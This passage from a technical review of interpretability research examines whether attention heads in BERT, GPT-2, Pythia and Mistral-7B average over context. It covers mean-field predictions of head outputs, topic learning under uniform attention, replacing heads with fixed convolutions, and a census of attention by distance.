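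The next step would be to record which MLP neurons' activations change and how much worse the model gets at predicting masked words. If neurons for topic or language stopped distinguishing between texts, BERT would be using its averages roughly as Gibson inferred from the weights of GPT-2 Small. If those neurons still distinguished between texts, other heads would have to be supplying the same information.

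No one appears to have published this experiment for BERT, but several 2026 studies ran parts of it on other models. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) compared fixing the attention of mostly diffuse heads with deleting those heads. However, they measured prediction and task scores, not the effect on MLP neurons.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) comes closer to removing broad heads. In a model that counts items in a text, deleting the four broadest heads reduced correct answers to 7%, compared with an average of 15% after deleting other heads from the same layers. But "broad" here means spreading attention over the items to be counted, which is more selective than averaging the whole text, and the experiment measured only the final count.

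The most suitable method is in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), which removes the position signal from the output of a group of heads and tracks what changes later in the model. Removing it raised the prediction loss by 0.0117 nats, about ten times as much as removing a random part of the same size. The researchers traced the change to attention heads in the next layers and didn't examine MLP neurons. The same procedure could be used to remove the text-specific part of the average from the output of BERT's broad heads and show which neurons depend on it.

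## Averaging during training and in larger language models

The BERT experiments changed a head's attention and measured the damage. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella instead predicted each head's output from its average behaviour over a large collection of text and measured how far the real output was from the prediction.

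For two tokens s and t from the vocabulary, they computed how much attention a head gives to t, on average, when the current token is s:

P_st = average of A_st over all positions where the current token is s

A_st is the head's total attention to all copies of t in the context, or zero if there are none. The head's attention mean field is the table of the averages of A_st. Adler and colleagues computed it for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about two thirds of the web text they used.

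### From a corpus average to a single passage

The table P describes a head's habits over a whole corpus. To predict what the head does in one passage, Adler and colleagues divide P_st by the average number of copies of t in the context. This gives W_st, the attention that each copy of t typically receives. If a passage contains n_t copies of t, the predicted attention to them is

Â_t = n_t W_st / Σ_u n_u W_su

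and the predicted output of the head is

ẑ = Σ_t Â_t μ_t

where μ_t is the vector the head copies from t, averaged over the corpus. Both sums include only tokens that occur in the passage.

Suppose a head typically gives 0.01 of its attention to each "of" and 0.03 to each "comet". If the context contains "of" three times and "comet" once, count times attention is 0.03 for both words, so each word gets half of the predicted attention. With average vectors of (1, 0) for "of" and (1, 6) for "comet", the predicted output is (1, 3). A second "comet" raises that word's share to two thirds and changes the output to (1, 4).

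The prediction is a weighted bag of words. It depends on the current token and on how often each token occurs, but not on word order. W_st combines the effects that Gibson separates into a kernel and a content factor. Unlike Gibson's linear summary, the prediction has a different denominator for each passage.

Adler and colleagues define a head's deviation as one minus the cosine similarity between its real and predicted outputs. A head can deviate because it attends to the words in unusual proportions, because earlier layers have added context to the vectors it copies, or because of the words' positions. For example, GPT-2's broad heads give recent words more weight, so the prediction will be inaccurate if a text has just changed subject, even though the head is still averaging. A large deviation therefore doesn't rule out a linear summary.

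The average deviation of GPT-2 Small's heads was 0.29 on 60 ordinary web passages and 0.46 on prompts where the model could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. Random tokens without repetition also gave 0.29, so average deviation alone doesn't measure how much useful work the heads do with the context. Adler and colleagues attribute the deviation on random tokens to unusual combinations of words.

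Replacing every head's output with its prediction raised GPT-2's loss on the ordinary passages by 2.36 nats, so the model typically gave the correct next token about a tenth of its former probability. Shuffling the context raised the loss by a similar amount, 2.53 nats. GPT-2 clearly needs more than bags of words, but the replacement test doesn't measure how much it relies on its broad heads, because the replacement changes those heads less than heads that pick out particular words, as with constant attention in BERT.

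### Predicting average token vectors

The corpus averages can also predict how a token's vector changes through the network. Adler and colleagues start with the token embeddings and use P to calculate what each head adds to each token's average vector. They then pass the result through the MLP and repeat both steps for every layer. They fit no parameters, and once they have measured P, they don't need to run any text through the model.

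They compared the predictions with the true average vectors on separate text. The table below gives the cosine similarity, averaged over layers, after subtracting the part all tokens share.

| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mean field | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| How often words occur within five words of each other | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
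| Each token alone, with no context | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| Query-blind: the same mixture for every current token | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| Key-blind: an equal share for each of the 1,000 tokens | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.061 |

Two of the Qwen figures, 0.258 and 0.061, reflect a numerical instability more than the quality of the weights. The method also worked less well for two Llama models. Their attention was as predictable as the other models', but passing an average vector through the MLP gave a poor estimate of the MLP's average output.

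Plain averaging can't explain why the tokens' average vectors differ. The query-blind version better indicates what uniform attention would do. A head that attends evenly to every position gives "of" more total attention than "comet" because "of" occurs more often, whereas the key-blind version gives them equal totals. Even the query-blind version did slightly worse than ignoring the context in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, and clearly worse in Qwen.

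However, these results are averages over a corpus, which leave out most of what a broad head could contribute. If a head adds a summary about astronomy to "the" in one text and a summary about religion in another, the average vector of "the" contains little of either. The comparison also removes anything a head adds equally to all tokens. A model could therefore rely on broad heads to identify the subject of each passage and still produce these results.

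### Averaging at the start of training

Adler and colleagues used the single-passage prediction to study training in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. At 19 checkpoints from each model's training, they replaced every head's output with the prediction wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most frequent, and measured the loss on 100,000 tokens of unseen text.

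Over about the first 100 steps, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, while training reduced the loss by more than 3 nats. In all three models, the effect of the replacement began to grow around step 128, after roughly 270 million tokens, as the models departed from their mean fields. Most of the increase came in a sharp rise around steps 1,000 to 2,000, when Pythia usually develops induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

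At the start of training, the heads attended almost evenly. The attention a head gave each copy of a token varied by a factor of only about 1.5 between tokens, as expected from random weights. By the end of training, it varied by a factor of more than 20. However, the heads differed a great deal, and some barely changed from their nearly uniform start. An evenly attending head in a trained model may therefore be left over from initialisation.

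The unchanged loss doesn't show that the averages were useful early in training, because the replacement would also have had no effect if the model wasn't using its heads yet. Adler and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a language model's predictions first resemble overall word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs. A model can make both kinds of prediction without information from other positions. Deleting the heads' outputs at the same checkpoints would show whether the averages contributed anything.

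The gap kept growing after induction appeared. By the end of training, the larger models had a lower loss than the smaller ones, but with mean-field attention the two groups had similar losses. Most of the larger models' advantage therefore came from processing that a weighted bag of words can't reproduce.

### What uniform attention can learn about topics

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) works out mathematically what a small model can learn while its attention is uniform. The model has a single attention layer and fills in masked words, as BERT does. It has no MLP layer, LayerNorm or residual connection.

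The proofs also make strong assumptions about the text. No word belongs to two topics, and all the words in a topic are equally common. Each document mixes a few topics in equal parts, with words drawn at random and without grammar. The documents are infinitely long, so the proportions of words are exact. The model minimises the squared error of its predictions, which is easier to analyse than the usual loss.

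In one case, every word has a fixed vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A uniform average of these vectors gives the proportion of each word in the document. Li and colleagues prove that the best value matrix then has one number for pairs of words from the same topic and a lower one for pairs from different topics. In effect, the model adds up the words from each topic and predicts masked words from the totals.

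Suppose a document is half astronomy and half religion, with ten words in each topic. After masking at BERT's rates, about 43% of the tokens are original astronomy words and another 43% are original religious ones. Mask symbols make up 12%, and the rest are random replacements. The value matrix divides astronomy's 43% among its ten words and multiplies by 1.16 to make up for the masking. Each astronomy word gets a probability of 5%, which matches its frequency in the original document. Words from absent topics get zero once the model has corrected for the random replacements.

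In the other case, the model learns the word vectors and the value matrix is fixed. Words from the same topic then get more similar vectors, on average, than words from different topics. If something similar happens in real models, it would help explain why a single neuron in GPT-2 gives high scores to "Jupiter", "comet" and "telescope" together.

Uniform attention isn't optimal even in this artificial setting. Li and colleagues prove that, with the value matrix fixed at its best value, the head should attend more to words from the same topic than to others, provided that the number of topics grows without limit and the number in each document grows more slowly. But when they trained models on artificial text of finite length, uniform attention gave only a slightly higher loss than learned attention. Averaging works well because the words in these documents have no meaningful order.

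Li and colleagues also explain why a model might pass through such a stage. If all matrices start near zero, the updates to the key and query matrices are small because each is multiplied by the other matrix. The update to the value matrix is instead multiplied by the attention weights, which add up to one, so the value matrix learns first, while attention is still nearly uniform. They saw this pattern for about the first 100 steps of training a four-layer model on Wikipedia, but it depends on the initial weights and the learning rate. With common default settings, the two stages usually aren't visible.

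The Pythia measurements fit this order of events, since attention hardly changed before step 128 while other parts of the models were learning. They are better evidence about ordinary language models than the four-layer experiment, but they don't show that the models learned topics in this period.

Li and colleagues tested fully trained models for topic structure, using 100 topics that a standard statistical method had found in Wikipedia. They left out stop words and assigned each remaining word to one topic. In BERT, the embeddings of words from the same topic were 1.11 to 1.21 times as similar as those of words from different topics, and the attention between them was 1.22 to 1.32 times as high. A BERT with random weights showed no difference.

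These ratios are averages over many texts and heads, so the attention ratio could come from many heads with a mild preference for related words or from a few with a strong one. The embeddings don't show that averaging heads were responsible either, because older methods that only learn which words occur together also give related words similar vectors.

### GPT-2 heads with predictable patterns

Adler and colleagues also ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by how far their outputs deviate from the mean-field prediction. They first averaged each head's output over the corpus for each current token. The averaging can hide cases where no bag of words could predict a head's output in a single passage.

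A very narrow head can still have a low score in the ranking. Consider a head that attends only to the previous token. If the context is "a bright comet", the head's output at "comet" comes entirely from "bright", and a bag of words doesn't show which word came just before. Over thousands of texts, however, the words before "comet" have stable frequencies, so the head's average output is predictable. Several previous-token heads score very low for this reason.

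Four of the lowest-scoring heads are in the first layer. Adler and colleagues describe heads 1, 2 and 10 as attending to copies of the current token, and head 7 as attending to the previous token. Gibson had classed heads 2 and 10 as broad, while noting that head 10 favours copies. The low scores can't show which description of head 2 is right, because its average output would be predictable under either.

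By contrast, first-layer head 11 has the tenth-highest score, and neither study could explain what it does. According to Gibson, its positional kernel is close to uniform. More than half of its deviation comes from value vectors that differ from their corpus averages. In the first layer, only position can cause this part of the deviation.

### Replacing heads with a fixed convolution

In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) looked for GPT-2 heads whose average attention depends only on the distance between tokens. He averaged each head's attention weights over four texts, using 64 positions, and measured how much the pattern changed when he shifted it along the text. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means as much change as in a random matrix. He called heads that scored below 0.5 "positional" and those that scored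 above 0.9 "content".

Seven of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads were positional. Thornton replaced each with a fixed convolution, a weighted sum of nearby tokens whose weights depend only on distance. In the first layer, such a head computes an exact linear summary. He also replaced seven content heads with either even attention or their own average attention pattern. The table shows the change in perplexity (lower is better).

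| Replacement | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads replaced | 5 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Positional heads, fixed convolution | +1.7% | +2.5% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| Content heads, even attention | +44.4% | +88.9% | +1.5% | +5.4% |
| Content heads, their own average pattern | +1.5% | −0.2% | +0.1% | +0.1% |

In GPT-2 Small, most of the 2.5% increase came from one head just below the cutoff, and replacing only the other six raised perplexity by 0.3%. Differences of a few tenths of a percent are probably too small to interpret, since Thornton measured perplexity on only six texts, but uniform attention did much more damage than that in the two smaller models. A fixed attention pattern can therefore be a good substitute even where uniform attention is not.

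But the positional heads probably don't summarise a passage. The positional heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer are heads 1, 3, 4 and 5, and none is among Gibson's six broad heads. The test is unlikely to find broad heads in GPT-2, because a head that attends evenly to everything so far gives each token less weight as the text gets longer, so its weights depend on more than distance.

Head 1 shows how an average can mislead. Gibson, Kamoda and colleagues all found that it attends to copies of the current token, so its attention depends on content, yet it has the most regular positional pattern of any head. In a short text, most words have no earlier copy, so the head attends mainly to the current token. An average over a few texts therefore makes it look as if the head follows a fixed rule of attending at distance zero. Always following that rule would barely change the head's output, because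 copies of a word have nearly the same value vector in the first layer.

Heads with predictable attention patterns can still be important. When Thornton deleted GPT-2 Small's heads one at a time, deleting heads with more regular patterns tended to do more damage. The rank correlation between the damage and the score, which is lower for more regular patterns, was −0.40. However, deleting a head also removes information that would be kept if the head were given a fixed attention pattern instead.

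The same test found 11 positional heads among BERT-base's 144 and 37 among ModernBERT's 264. Some of these could be broad heads, because a head that can attend in both directions and spreads its attention evenly has the same weights at every position. However, perfectly even attention would score 0, and BERT's lowest score was 0.32.

### Position and topic in later layers

Head 10 in the second layer of GPT-2 Small attends widely over the context but seems to carry information about position, so broad attention does not prove that a head summarises the topic. Adler and colleagues grouped it with four other heads in the second and third layers. For a given current token, 90% to 99% of the variation in these heads' outputs lies in the directions that GPT-2 uses for position. An average of positions indicates roughly how much text has come before. In a head that attends evenly, the average position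 is about 50 at the 100th token and 250 at the 500th.

Head 8 in the tenth layer is a better candidate for a head that carries information about topic. Adler and colleagues took the eight positions where its output differed most from the prediction and used a tool to estimate which words each difference made the model more likely to produce. In all eight cases, the words named the document's topic. This is evidence about individual passages, unlike the ranking of heads.

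Eight extreme examples can't show what the head normally does, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT makes clear. They also don't show that the head averages. Most of the head's deviation comes from the vectors it copies rather than from unusual attention, so earlier layers had probably already added the topic information to those tokens. The head could then collect the topic from one or two positions.

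### A census of Mistral-7B

For larger models, the most complete survey is the census of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads in Oskin's *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. Oskin ran the model on passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted each head's attention into categories, such as the previous token, earlier copies of the current token, and content words more than 64 tokens back. The census leaves out attention sinks, which took 60% of all attention.

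The census classes 1,005 heads as diffuse because no single category takes most of their attention. In the median head, the largest category gets 23%. A diffuse head doesn't necessarily spread its attention over many tokens at once. A head that attends only to the previous token at one word and only to a distant copy at the next would count as diffuse without averaging anything.

The attention by distance, pooled over all heads, shows a strong preference for nearby text:

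| Tokens back | Share of attention | Share per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2–8 | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| 9–16 | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 17–64 | 12.7% | 0.26% |

The last column is approximate because the census counts some tokens at these distances under other categories, such as copies of the current token. Another 36% of the attention goes to words more than 64 tokens back, about half of it to function words like "the" and "of". If every head attended evenly, more than 90% would go that far back by the 1,000th token. Oskin notes that individual heads also spread their attention smoothly over distance, which is compatible with many decaying averages, but he didn't measure how evenly each head attends in a single passage.

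One experiment suggests that an unwanted average can be harmful. Oskin took the attention that heads gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers he reports, this did more damage than deleting the heads' output. Uniform attention may do similar harm in BERT's SEP heads.

Oskin also describes distant text in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as "a bag rather than a sequence", but he is describing how the models select one passage from many, whereas a broad head mixes them together. Beyond a few thousand tokens, the models find a passage by the words it shares with the question, and its exact position hardly matters. Each passage keeps its own word order because the model recorded it in the keys and values while reading the passage. When a question describes a distant passage without using any of its words, the models find it at most 16% of the time, compared with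 95% when it is nearby.
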